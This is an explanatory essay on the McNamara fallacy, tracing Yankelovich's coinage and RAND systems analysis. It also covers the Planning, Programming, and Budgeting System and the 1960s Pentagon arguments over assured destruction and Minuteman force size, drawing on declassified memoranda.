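# The McNamara fallacy and the limits of quantified defense requirements

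## What is the McNamara fallacy?

The McNamara fallacy is the error of basing decisions on what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant or nonexistent. It is named after Robert McNamara, who briefly ran the Ford Motor Company before serving as US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. *Leadership lessons untold*, a history of his later years at the World Bank, notes that critics remember him for an obsession with "management by numbers". Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher with his own marketing research firm, coined the phrase on 15 October 1971 in "The New Odds", a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York.

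Yankelovich was talking about marketing. He thought business and government had been right to celebrate McNamara's method, but he complained about what happens when people apply it too literally. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the four steps of the decline as a magazine printed them. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich did not object to. Second, they disregard whatever is hard to measure or assign it an arbitrary number, which he called "artificial and misleading". He called it "blindness" to take the third step and presume that what is hard to measure can't matter much, and "suicide" to take the fourth and say that it doesn't exist.

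The magazine *Sales Management* printed the steps on 15 November 1971, a month after the speech, though writers often date them to 1972. Stavrow, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, credits them to a 1972 Yankelovich study called "Corporate Priorities", and a MetaFilter post also titled *The McNamara Fallacy* (2018) gives the same year. Two other sources fit the earlier date. Nason and Armstrong (1972), in *Role Conflict*, cite a *Wall Street Journal* page of 24 November 1971 for a Yankelovich speech to the club, and Kodak's president, Zornow (1971), in *The Meaning of Marketing*, addressed the same club on 15 October.

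Most retellings tie the fallacy to the Vietnam War, especially to the body count, the reported number of enemy dead used to measure progress. Yankelovich may have been thinking at least as much of Ford. A reader's comment on the newsletter Sketchplanations traces the phrase to Yankelovich's work with the company when McNamara was there. Historians still disagree about whether McNamara deserved the label.

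The idea is slightly older than the name. In *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), the historian David Hackett Fischer described a "quantitative fallacy", the assumption that facts matter in proportion to how easily they can be counted. Fischer was writing about how scholars choose evidence about the past. Yankelovich applied the idea to people deciding what to do next, where the same mistake has worse consequences.

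### Systems analysis

McNamara's method at the Pentagon was systems analysis, which compares military forces by their cost and their contribution to a stated objective. Economists at RAND, a research organization that worked largely for the Air Force, developed much of it in the 1950s. Charles Hitch and Roland McKean set out its economic principles in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). Hitch then became McNamara's comptroller, and Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen, also from RAND, joined the Defense Department.

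These economists wanted to replace a method that also set defense needs by number. Enthoven and Rowen (1961), in *Defense Planning and Organization*, called it the "requirements approach" and gave the example of Senator Barry Goldwater, who urged the Air Force in 1956 to name the number of planes and men it needed and "let the money take care of itself". They objected that a requirement for so many aircraft fixes the means before anyone has compared other ways of doing the job. It also relies, they argued, on a single forecast of the enemy's forces, even though the enemy could choose differently, perhaps in response to American choices. And it treats each program as all or nothing, so nobody asks what the last tenth of it is worth. They wrote that there is nothing absolute about national security, since a country buys more or less of it and gives up other things to do so.

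Another RAND analyst, Quade (1965), laid out the five parts of the alternative in *Cost-Effectiveness*, for a symposium in Washington. The analyst needs an objective, a list of options, the cost of each, a model that predicts what each would achieve, and a criterion for ranking them. In the narrow version, cost-effectiveness analysis, the analyst looks for the option that achieves the most for a given cost or costs the least for a given result. Quade compared this to a family buying a television, which knows what it wants and only has to weigh picture quality against price. If the same family comes into money and must choose between a third car, a piano and a country club membership, the hard part is working out what it wants. Quade reserved the name "systems analysis" for this broader inquiry.

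In a hypothetical case, a country wants to be able to land 10,000 tons of supplies for a distant ally within ten days of a crisis. It can buy cargo ships at $200 million each, with running costs of $40 million a year, or transport aircraft at $100 million each, with running costs of $20 million a year. Over ten years, a ship therefore costs $600 million and an aircraft $300 million. The ally's only port has few berths, so each ship after the second adds fewer tons than the one before.

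| Purchase | Ten-year cost | Extra tons landed | Cost per extra ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ship | $600 million | 3,000 | $200,000 |
| Second ship | $600 million | 3,000 | $200,000 |
| Third ship | $600 million | 1,500 | $400,000 |
| Fourth ship | $600 million | 600 | $1,000,000 |
| Each aircraft | $300 million | 500 | $600,000 |

The cheapest way to reach 10,000 tons is to buy three ships and five aircraft for $3.3 billion. Twenty aircraft would do the same job for $6 billion. The table also shows that the first 7,500 tons, from the ships, cost $1.8 billion, and the last 2,500 cost nearly as much, $1.5 billion. A flat requirement for 10,000 tons would have hidden this. A minister can now ask whether that $1.5 billion would do more good elsewhere. Comparing what the next dollar buys in each use is central to the method.

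In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) recalled a lecture in which Hitch showed that an analyst choosing among four values for each of ten features of a weapon would face four to the tenth power alternatives, or a little over a million. Wohlstetter, also at RAND, thought that asking a useful question and inventing good alternatives mattered more than building the model. Analysts forgot this, he thought, because calculation took up most of their time and was the easiest part to teach. He also defended the method on a point relevant to later criticism. He argued that generals deciding by experience also make assumptions and leave things out, whereas systems analysts write their assumptions down, so other people can attack them.

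### The planning and budgeting system

The Pentagon had to change how it drew up budgets before the method could govern spending. Enthoven and Rowen had complained that the services planned their forces without knowing the cost, and that Congress voted money by type of purchase (personnel, procurement, construction) instead of by military purpose, such as air defense or antisubmarine warfare. Nobody could give up a new bomber to pay for a better shelter for the bombers already in service, because the money for each was in a different account under a different committee.

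McNamara's answer was the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System. The *Final Report* (2024) of the Commission on PPBE Reform, which Congress set up, describes how the system's successor works. In the planning phase, officials turn national strategy into guidance for the services. In the programming phase, each service proposes its people, equipment and forces for the next several years within a fixed total, and analysts in the Secretary's office test the proposals and recommend changes. In the budgeting phase, the comptroller's staff check the prices and prepare the request to Congress. The department added a fourth phase, execution, in 2003, which put the E in PPBE.

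The commission credited the process with making leaders compare alternatives and look beyond the current year. The people it interviewed complained most often that the process was slow. The commission also found that the budget still reached Congress under headings such as "Aircraft Procurement, Air Force", a format close to the one Enthoven and Rowen had objected to 63 years earlier.

The commission recommended replacing the process with a new Defense Resourcing System. After the Pentagon announced an overhaul of its weapons buying in November 2025, Blank (2025), in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, prematurely declared the last of McNamara's system dead. The comptroller's page, the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*, still describes the process as something to modernize, and the department's *Acquisition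 Transformation Strategy* calls for reforming it faster.

### Four different errors

People use "McNamara fallacy" for almost any decision that went wrong because someone relied on a number. This usage lumps together at least four errors that need different remedies. The supply example can illustrate them all.

A false count is a wrong figure for the thing someone set out to count. For example, port crews might report 3,000 tons ashore when 2,200 arrived. An honest audit would correct the figure, and nobody has misunderstood what tonnage is useful for. Estimates can be wrong in the same way without any dishonesty. Quade cited one analyst's opinion that a highly competent forecaster working before the Second World War would have put Soviet deaths at a third or a quarter of the true figure, even knowing how each weapon would perform and how many people it would threaten.

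A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know, and a poor proxy can mislead even when the count is perfect. Here tons landed stand in for the ally's ability to hold out, but ten thousand tons of tents will not help an army that is short of ammunition. Enthoven and Rowen wrote that it is "all too easy" to judge the Pacific fleet by its number of ships when the question is what the fleet can do. Quade's example was deterrence, which exists only in the enemy's mind, where analysts cannot measure it. They instead use the number of people an attack would kill or the area of roof it would destroy, and the Pentagon's criteria for nuclear damage were proxies of this kind. Quade warned that a force able to kill 50 percent more people does not supply 50 percent more deterrence, and might in some circumstances supply less.

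A proxy can also start out sound and become unreliable because people gain by changing it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if an army promotes supply officers by the tonnage they land, they will load sandbags, which are heavy and quick to stow. The tally is still accurate, but tonnage is no longer the fair guide to useful supplies that it was before promotions depended on it. If the officers instead lie about the tonnage, the reward has produced a false count. In practice the two problems often occur together. A better audit will catch the false reports, but to stop officers from loading sandbags, the army has to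 change what it rewards.

An omitted factor matters to the decision but does not appear in the calculation. The table above assumes that the ally's government will open its port. It has no column for the chance that the government will back out, and measuring cargo more carefully would not add one. Rufus Phillips, a CIA veteran of Vietnam, tells the best-known story of such an omission in *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008). Early in 1962, McNamara was listing measures for tracking the war, and the Air Force general Edward Lansdale told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara penciled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of the rural Vietnamese. By Phillips's account, McNamara then erased it and made a sarcastic remark about measuring it.

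Every analysis leaves things out, and doing so is not in itself a fallacy. Quade listed a weapon system's flexibility, its effect on national prestige and its domestic politics as considerations that might deserve as much weight as any calculated outcome of a war. He said the decisionmaker would have to judge them without a measure. Omitting a factor is harmless when it affects every option equally, because the ranking stays the same, but it can mislead when the factor affects some options more than others. If the aircraft can land at inland fields that are sure to stay open, a closed port stops only the ships, and leaving the port out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it will certainly open.

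Giving the missing factor a made-up probability just repeats the arbitrary number of Yankelovich's second step. A partial solution is to ask how large the factor would have to be to change the decision. Judged by expected tonnage, the third ship beats an aircraft only if the port has more than a two-thirds chance of opening, since $400,000 divided by two-thirds is $600,000. The minister needs to know only whether the chance is above or below two-thirds, and a diplomat who knows the ally's cabinet may be able to judge that. This works less well when the missing factor is something like the feelings of a rural population, because it isn't clear what scale to use.

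Yankelovich's steps are mainly about this last kind of error, since they involve no miscounting or gaming of targets. The arbitrary number in the second step is at best a poor proxy, but the rest of the sequence describes how something left out for convenience comes to be seen as unimportant or nonexistent. An analyst who leaves the port out because it is hard to handle, and says so, has done nothing wrong yet, but the omission becomes a mistake once the minister forgets about it.

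People inside and around the Pentagon saw the danger well before 1971. Wohlstetter noted in 1958 that systems analyses seldom gave the enemy full freedom to act. Quade told his audience in 1965 that analysts might neglect, deliberately exclude or wrongly weigh factors they could not rigorously measure, and that they could be "mesmerized" by the precision of their own numbers. He also cited Francis Kane, an Air Force colonel who had written in *Fortune* the year before that scientific methods could not handle the acts of will that determine how a war goes. Quade thought such critics misunderstood how officials used the calculations, and that better analysis, with more care about where analysis ended and judgment began, would reduce the risk.

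## How did the Pentagon turn nuclear deterrence into a number?

McNamara's Pentagon used the damage American weapons could still do to the Soviet Union after a Soviet surprise attack as a proxy for deterrence. McNamara called the ability to do a stated amount of such damage "assured destruction". Enthoven, who led the Pentagon's systems analysis office, said in a television interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Alain Enthoven, 1986*) that McNamara wanted plainer words than the analysts' "urban-industrial fatalities", or "U.I. Fat." for short. Enthoven also said that assured destruction was a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy. The plans for using them did not change when McNamara adopted it.

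McNamara explained his reasoning in secret memoranda to the president, starting with a 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. Some of the sharpest criticism of the numbers appears in notes that White House officials wrote to one another about the memoranda.

### From missiles to deaths

In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara began the calculation by assuming a well-coordinated surprise attack in which the Soviet Union aimed all its available missiles at American nuclear forces, keeping only reloads and bombers for American cities. He expected more than half of the American force to survive such an attack in 1970. His analysts then subtracted the weapons that would fail to work and those that Soviet defenses would stop, and estimated how many people the remaining warheads would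 kill and how much industry they would destroy in Soviet cities.

Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, each carrying one warhead. If 60 percent survive an attack, 80 percent of the survivors work and 90 percent of those get past the defenses, the country can deliver 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 432 warheads. If its leaders think 200 delivered warheads are enough, they need 463 missiles. If they guess that only 30 percent will survive, they need 926, the same number they would need if they kept the 60 percent guess but decided to deliver 400 warheads.

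This part of the method produced useful results. The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared the Minuteman II, a missile kept in underground silos, with the submarine-launched Polaris A-3. Over ten years, the Minuteman cost $4.5 million per thousand pounds of payload and the Polaris $14.2 million. Counting only payload that would work and survive a heavy Soviet attack, the Minuteman cost $62 million per thousand pounds and the Polaris $31.8 million. A planner who counted only the missiles in the inventory would have chosen the Minuteman, the more expensive option if such an attack occurred.

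McNamara also tested the force against stronger defenses than he expected the Soviets to build. The 1966 memorandum considered a Soviet antimissile network costing $25 billion over five years, with 2,475 long-range and 1,800 short-range interceptors by 1972. He concluded that new multiple-warhead submarine missiles and devices to confuse Soviet radar would keep the American deterrent adequate.

The last step, from warheads to damage, depended heavily on how damage was defined. In another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written late that year about missile defense, McNamara counted destruction "by blast and radiation alone", which leaves out fire, hunger and the collapse of medical care. The resulting error is at least in a known direction, since an analyst who underestimates the damage from each weapon will ask for too many weapons.

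The measure of industry was less stable. Until 1965, analysts combined the Soviet Union's war industries with its total industrial output. The war plants stood close together, so a few weapons appeared to destroy a large share of industry. When analysts switched to total output alone, the estimated damage fell at every level of attack, although they had only changed the definition.

### How the criterion changed

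McNamara then needed to say how much damage was enough. According to *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, by Budget Bureau director Kermit Gordon (1963), McNamara's draft of 13 November 1963 required American forces to be able to destroy 150 cities, 30 percent of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry, and the government and its military controls. McNamara revised these levels over the next few years.

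| Date | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | 30% (68 million people) | 50% |
| December 1964 | 25% (55 million people) | More than two-thirds |
| November 1965 | Still secret | 50% |
| January 1968 | 20–25% | 50% |

The 1964 figures come from the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. In it McNamara admitted that how much destruction would deter "cannot be answered precisely". He wrote that it seemed "reasonable to assume" losses on this scale would end the Soviet Union as a national society. He thought any industrialized nation would find such losses intolerable, so the threat of them should deter. He offered no other argument for choosing 25 percent rather than, say, 15.

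A year later McNamara wrote that the government could not state the necessary level of destruction with precision and did not need to. Yet he insisted that "it must be provided regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved". Enthoven and Rowen had attacked this way of thinking in 1961, when they objected to military requirements that treated security as an absolute. McNamara did weigh costs when he chose between missiles and bombers and when he decided how far to protect American cities, but not when he set the level of destruction.

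The industrial figure dropped between 1964 and 1965, when the definition of industry also changed, so the drop may reflect the new definition more than any new view of the Soviet leaders. The fall in the population figure from 30 percent to between 20 and 25 percent is harder to explain that way. Based on the 1963 figures, each percentage point represented more than two million people.

The public numbers are not fully consistent. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) said that 400 American weapons averaging more than a megaton each (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT) could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. His own analysts' published estimates show 100 one-megaton weapons destroying more than half of Soviet industry. The two statements probably rest on different assumptions, or McNamara was rounding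 down.

RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, an earlier critique of the idea that a small retaliatory force would be enough, used a much lower number, ten million Soviet dead, as its example of a standard. It argued that in some crises Soviet leaders might expect to lose far more than that by waiting. On this view, no fixed level of damage deters in all circumstances, because a government compares what it expects to lose by attacking with what it expects to lose by holding back. McNamara recognized the problem, writing in 1966 that assured destruction had to work even in a crisis, when the alternatives might otherwise drive an enemy to war. That is a reason to choose a high number, but it doesn't determine which one.

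### Diminishing returns

Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the best-known version of the damage estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The State Department's Office of the Historian summarizes them in an *Editorial Note* and adds that McNamara used the same figures in his statements to Congress. The unit is the one-megaton equivalent, which puts warheads of different sizes on a common scale. The last two columns show what each hundred weapons adds.

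| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Added deaths | Added industrial damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (37 million people) | 59% | 15 points | 59 points |
| 200 | 21% | 72% | 6 points | 13 points |

The second hundred weapons would kill 40 percent as many people as the first hundred and destroy 22 percent as much industry. Enthoven and Smith wrote that adding still more weapons would do more damage, but with sharply diminishing returns for the money. Enthoven called this reaching the "flat of the curve". On a graph of targets destroyed against number of missiles, the line climbs steeply and then levels off.

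One hundred weapons easily pass the industrial test in the 1968 criterion but fail the population test. Two hundred just reach the population test's lower end of 20 percent killed. On these estimates, the number of Soviet dead therefore determines the size of the force, and the industrial test does not affect it.

The curve flattens because of where Soviet citizens lived. Carl Kaysen, who had been deputy to Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the first weapons go to the biggest cities and later ones to smaller and smaller places, so each adds less than the one before. A country with the same leaders but a more scattered population would have a different curve, but there is no reason to think its leaders would be proportionally easier or harder to frighten.

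The curve can show where extra weapons add too little damage to justify their cost, but it can't show how much damage is enough to deter. If the prospect of losing 5 percent of the population would stop Soviet leaders, a hundred weapons are far too many, but if they would accept losing 21 percent, two hundred are too few. The curve is the same in both cases. Enthoven and Smith openly described the criterion as a "judgment" that McNamara reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted.

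Major W. Y. Smith of the White House staff had spotted a further gap while McNamara's 1963 proposals were under discussion. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, he pointed out that falling returns are not a reason to stop buying. A business keeps expanding as long as the next unit earns more than it costs, even if it earns less than the one before. Smith applied this test to lives. He calculated that if the United States struck first, adding 450 missiles to 950 would save another 45 million Americans and West Europeans, at about $62 a life. He asked whether it was "somewhat absurd" to set military requirements this way, but thought the Pentagon's method must eventually lead to it.

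His point applies to assured destruction too, and is even harder to answer there. To know when to stop adding missiles, an analyst would need to know how much each extra million threatened deaths reduces the chance of war, and nobody had evidence on that. Kaysen later said that unacceptable damage was "a bit arbitrary" and that "fortunately we have no experience of it". The lack of evidence is a fair defense of McNamara as well as a criticism, because he had to choose some number of missiles and could not have found the right one by experiment.

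### 950 missiles or 1,200

The choice of a number became a practical dispute in the autumn of 1963. McNamara's draft of 31 August proposed 1,200 Minuteman missiles by 1969, and Kaysen asked in a ten-page reply to Bundy whether 950 would be enough. The Office of the Historian's *October 1963* document list attributes the reply to Kaysen and dates it 25 October. Major Smith's memorandum confirms the attribution, since he mentions that Kaysen had shown him the comments.

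Kaysen's text, published by the Office of the Historian, reproduces the Pentagon's estimates of the damage American forces could do after a Soviet first strike. The number of Minuteman missiles varies across the estimates, while submarines and other weapons stay fixed.

| Minuteman missiles | Killed, expected case | Killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
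|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 17% | 57% | 30% |
| 600 | 59% | 18% | 70% | 32% |
| 950 | 68% | 25% | 82% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 30% | 88% | 51% |
| 1,400 | 73% | 33% | 90% | 55% |

In the expected case, the other forces would kill nearly half the Soviet population without any Minuteman missiles. Kaysen thought the difference between 68 and 71 percent clearly did not justify 250 more missiles. The argument for 1,200 therefore rested on the pessimistic case, where the result depends on the standard chosen. If the standard is destroying half of Soviet industry, 950 missiles fail at 45 percent and 1,200 pass at 51. If it is killing a quarter of the population, both forces pass, but at 30 percent only the larger force does. An official who preferred either number could pick a plausible standard to support it. Kaysen wrote that the Pentagon's argument would justify 950 with small changes of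 emphasis.

The pessimistic columns also fit poorly with the idea of a curve that steadily flattens. The first 600 Minutemen raise Soviet deaths by one percentage point, and the next 350 raise them by seven. This is probably because a heavy Soviet attack would destroy most of a small force, so missiles add many deaths only once there are more than the attacker can destroy. Planners who believed the pessimistic case had some reason to want a larger force, and the curve was still far from flat at 950 missiles.

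By November the Pentagon had revised the table, and McNamara had adopted the standard of killing 30 percent of the population and destroying half of industry. In the new estimates for the pessimistic case, 950 missiles would kill 29 percent of the population and destroy exactly half of industry, while 1,000 would kill 30 percent and destroy 51 percent. Gordon told Johnson that the smaller force "virtually" met the objective, and that under expected conditions the United States could meet it with no Minuteman missiles at all.

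### The odds of the worst case

Kaysen then asked how likely the pessimistic case was. It combined six assumptions unfavorable to the United States. The Soviet Union would have nationwide fallout protection and antimissile defenses for 10 to 15 cities, which he counted as one assumption. Its missile force would be at the top of the predicted range, and its missiles would be more reliable and more accurate than expected. American missiles would be less reliable and less able to survive an attack than expected.

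The Pentagon had described each of these as the worst outcome consistent with the evidence. Kaysen generously assumed that each was as likely as the expected outcome, giving it a chance of one half. The chance of all six is then one half to the sixth power, or 1 in 64, just under 2 percent. He asked how much insurance the country should buy against something so unlikely. The 250 extra missiles would cost about $1 billion over five years.

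Multiplying Kaysen's six factors is valid only if they are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help an analyst estimate the others. They probably weren't independent. If American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet missile program, it could easily have underestimated the number, accuracy and reliability of the missiles together. More accurate Soviet missiles would also destroy more American silos, so two of the factors overlap.

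If the first piece of bad luck has a chance of one half, and each later one has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 1 in 6. But "worst consistent with the evidence" ought to mean something less likely than one half. If each factor has a one-in-five chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is 1 in 15,625. Kaysen's 1 in 64 falls between these figures, and he had no data to narrow the range.

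Kaysen's calculation also counts only the case in which all six things go wrong. On his assumptions, the chance that at least five go wrong is 7 in 64, or about 11 percent. Whether five would bring 950 missiles below the standard depends on which five. His estimate is still a useful warning that combining many cautious assumptions can produce a very unlikely scenario. He complained that the Air Force did this by adding a safety margin at every step and then multiplying the margins together.

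McNamara said publicly in 1967 that planners had to assume the "worst plausible case". He was more careful in his 1964 memorandum, which distinguished three kinds of uncertainty: whether a weapon could be built, whether it would work in war, and what the enemy would do. He called the last perhaps the most pervasive. He wrote that deciding how far to insure against these uncertainties was one of the hardest judgments to make, and that "no mechanical rule" could replace it.

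### New reasons for the same force

Kaysen's most damaging observation was that McNamara's justification for the planned force shifted across three years of memoranda. In 1961 McNamara justified it by its ability to strike Soviet military targets in a controlled way. According to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2*, he wanted to avoid both a bare minimum deterrent and a force fully able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. In 1962 he put more weight on limiting damage to the United States if deterrence failed. In 1963 assured destruction became the main argument.

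| Memorandum | Main justification | US ballistic missiles planned | Urgent Soviet targets expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | Controlled strikes on military targets | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963, for 1969 | Assured destruction | 1,972 | 750 |

From 1961 to 1963 the planned American force shrank by less than 1 percent, while the estimated number of urgent targets fell by 39 percent. The plan therefore went from 1.6 missiles per urgent target to 2.6. One would expect that ratio to fall if the government were giving up on destroying Soviet forces.

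McNamara had a substantive reason to change his argument. The August draft showed that even 1,950 Minutemen and $80 billion worth of defenses could not keep American casualties below 30 million, so limiting damage had become a much less realistic goal. A planner may also keep a force that serves several purposes while changing his mind about which matters most, but he can't claim that each new purpose independently requires the same number of missiles.

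In his covering note to Bundy, Kaysen wrote that the loose connection between argument and numbers "might indicate" that McNamara had judged 1,200 to be "the minimum the Services will accept". He called this one way to read the evidence, and added that the 1,200 might not be a final commitment, because the budget funded only 50 of the extra 250 missiles. He did not press for a cut, because the immediate saving was small and he did not want to give an issue to "Goldwaterism", the hawkish politics of the senator who would run against Johnson in 1964. He suspected that Enthoven would respond by changing the rationale but not the figures.

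There is good evidence that the services' wishes constrained McNamara. In September 1961 the Air Force's chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, objected to forces substantially below the levels the services recommended (*Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, 1961). Two months later General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy that the military thought the program too small and that several White House staff members thought it too big (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*). When the Budget Bureau proposed a slower build-up in November 1963, McNamara refused (Spurgeon Keeny, *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963*), and the question went to the president. In summarizing the case against his own proposal, Gordon noted that most of the Joint Chiefs had already agreed to McNamara's numbers and that it would be difficult to sell Congress a budget with no further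 growth in nuclear forces.

Enthoven eventually conceded much of this. He recalled that White House advisers had noticed that his curve was also fairly flat between 800 and 1,000 missiles, and he admitted that they "had a reasonable point". But he replied that politics limited how much the administration could cut at once, since it was already retiring some 1,500 B-47 bombers and canceling several missile programs while the public worried about a Soviet build-up. Kaysen, whose group had thought five or six hundred missiles would be enough, agreed that such a decision is "not merely the conclusion of a seminar".

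But the analysis did help McNamara limit the missile force. By Enthoven's account, the Air Force wanted about 2,400 Minutemen, and it had treated McNamara's earlier talk of selective strikes on military targets as grounds for an open-ended list of new weapons, since there were always more targets. Assured destruction gave McNamara a point at which he could say the country had enough, and the flattening curve helped him defend it against the Air Force. The analysis was much better at ruling out 2,400 missiles than at choosing between 950 and 1,200. He eventually settled on 1,000, and his memoranda of 1965 and 1966 recommended keeping the force there.

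## Did the nuclear calculations ignore resolve and perceptions?

A government deters an attack by convincing another government that attacking would leave it worse off than holding back. The other government has to believe that the defender could do great damage in reply and probably would. McNamara's damage tables covered only the ability to do damage and left out resolve, the willingness to accept harm or run risks for a goal. His critics concluded that a force could meet the Pentagon's standard and still fail to deter.

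Suppose Soviet leaders value a piece of territory at 5 units and their cities at 100. They will leave the territory alone if they see more than a 5 percent chance that seizing it would bring American retaliation. If they put the chance at 1 percent, the expected loss is only 1 unit, so seizing the territory looks worthwhile. More missiles would hardly change this. In the Pentagon's published estimates, going from 100 to 200 delivered weapons raised Soviet deaths by 40 percent, which would raise the expected loss to about 1.4 units. Persuading Soviet leaders that the chance was 6 percent would deter them without any new missiles.

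Soviet leaders might expect the United States to retaliate against their cities after an all-out attack but doubt that it would after a limited one. If a Soviet attack had already destroyed American cities, a president would have little left to protect by holding back. If Soviet troops had only seized West Berlin, attacking Soviet cities would invite the destruction of American cities that were still standing.

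McNamara's defenders can use the same arithmetic. If Soviet leaders valued their cities at 1,000 units, even a 1 percent chance of retaliation would protect the territory. Much of the later argument was about whether nuclear war is so terrible that a faint risk of it deters almost everything, and no one could settle that question with the damage tables.

### Objections from the services

The first military critics complained mainly about who was making the decisions. In September 1963 Admiral George Anderson, newly retired as chief of naval operations, told the National Press Club that the Pentagon's analysts were working "above the professional military level" when they should have been advising it. *Cost/Effectiveness—Tool or Club?* (Air Force Magazine, 1963) quoted the speech and also objected to the analysis itself. McNamara had told Congress that strategic retaliatory forces, unlike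 most others, lent themselves to "reasonably precise calculation". The article replied that McNamara's comparison of bombers and missiles covered only the destruction of known targets, and that missiles could not search for mobile or unknown ones.

That is a fair point about an omitted factor, but it doesn't concern resolve, and an analyst could have added reconnaissance to the comparison. The magazine's other main example was about a poor proxy. By its account, wartime statistics showed that the enemy sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, so larger convoys lost a smaller share. But larger convoys waited longer for ships and cargo, sailed at the speed of the slowest vessel and took longer to unload, so they delivered less in a given time.

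The services also had their own interests. Enthoven accused some people of fighting for a favorite weapon "because it symbolizes a way of life". The Air Force wanted bombers, and arguments based on flexibility and experience favored bombers. Those arguments could still be right, but military judgment could be as biased as any calculation.

An essay published that December in *Proceedings* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1964) challenged the idea of "unacceptable losses", on which the whole calculation depended. Some analysts thought that the Soviet Union, having lost 25 to 30 million people in the Second World War, would accept such losses again to eliminate its main rival. Others concluded from the same deaths that it would do almost anything to avoid a repetition. Estimates of the casualties Americans might accept ranged from two million to almost 100 million. The essay added that the level of acceptable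 losses could change with the crisis, because leaders who think their country's survival is at stake will accept more.

The essay also covered perceptions of the Polaris submarine. Americans found it reassuring because it could survive an attack and had no need to fire first. The Soviets apparently saw a weapon that could get close to their coast and strike without warning. The author doubted that any fixed number x of missiles could guarantee stability, "whether x equals 50, 500, or 5,000".

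The author advised against pushing an opponent too far because of a presumed military advantage, and he was not arguing for a bigger force. He also thought uncertainty could help the defender, because an aggressor could never rule out a reply that seemed irrational. But McNamara had to budget for a specific number of missiles, and the essay offered no way to choose that number.

### Schlesinger's explanation

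James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, blamed such omissions on a lingering preference for formal models. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), he argued that this preference led analysts to neglect important variables that their methods could not handle. He added that analysts can usually express costs in dollars, but the benefits may be numerous and impossible to compare except by arbitrary judgment. A comparison of costs and benefits then became "primarily a crude cost comparison". Yankelovich described a similar decline four years later, and Schlesinger's account offers a reason for it.

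Schlesinger thought politics made matters worse. Agencies picked the data that suited them, and their superiors asked hard questions only when they disliked the answer. The Bureau of Reclamation, for example, had estimated the costs of a dam in Marble Canyon assuming it would run at 80 percent of capacity. The bureau later lowered that figure to 50 percent, and nobody made it redo the estimate. If most of the dam's costs were fixed, each unit of electricity would have cost about 60 percent more.

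Schlesinger (1967), in *On Relating Non-Technical Elements to System Studies*, defended leaving out political and social factors to study one critical part of a problem. Difficulties arose when officials used the results to make decisions, because the studies contained unstated political assumptions.

The adversary was the hardest factor to include. In a third paper, *Organizational Structures and Planning*, Schlesinger (1967) argued that a government's picture of its rival is an oversimplified version of the rival's past behavior, and that usually only a shock changes it. The rival's own bureaucracy also pushes it toward behavior that outsiders consider irrational. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024), a sympathetic study of Schlesinger's career, describes his complaint that McNamara imagined Soviet leaders who reasoned as Americans did. In a 1967 draft, Schlesinger wrote that calculations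 of deterrent damage must use "the values of the country being deterred".

Schlesinger criticized systems analysis but wanted to keep it. He gave it "two and a half cheers" because it sharpened officials' judgment and exposed hidden interests, and he called McNamara one of the nation's great public servants. He wanted analysts to study the adversary more closely, which is a harder demand than asking them to respect what they cannot measure.

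### What the State Department asked

Officials inside the government also raised the questions about resolve and perceptions that the calculations left out. In late 1966 Jeffrey Kitchen (1966), head of the State Department's politico-military staff, sent the Secretary of State a review of McNamara's latest memorandum on strategic forces. The review accepted the main calculation that American missile warheads would rise from 1,400 to more than 4,000 by 1972, and that the planned force could kill about a third of the Soviet population even against a much larger Soviet effort than the Pentagon expected. It described a deliberate Soviet nuclear attack as highly unlikely, even in a crisis.

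Each country could now devastate the other after absorbing a first strike, so the United States would probably be more cautious in confrontations. Kitchen's staff then asked whether this would "invite more aggressive Soviet behavior", a question the calculation did not cover. They thought Soviet leaders might try new threats over places like Berlin, but considered such a policy very risky for the Soviet Union. They expected Soviet leaders to use their country's image of growing strength mainly for propaganda and to weaken the allies' trust in American promises.

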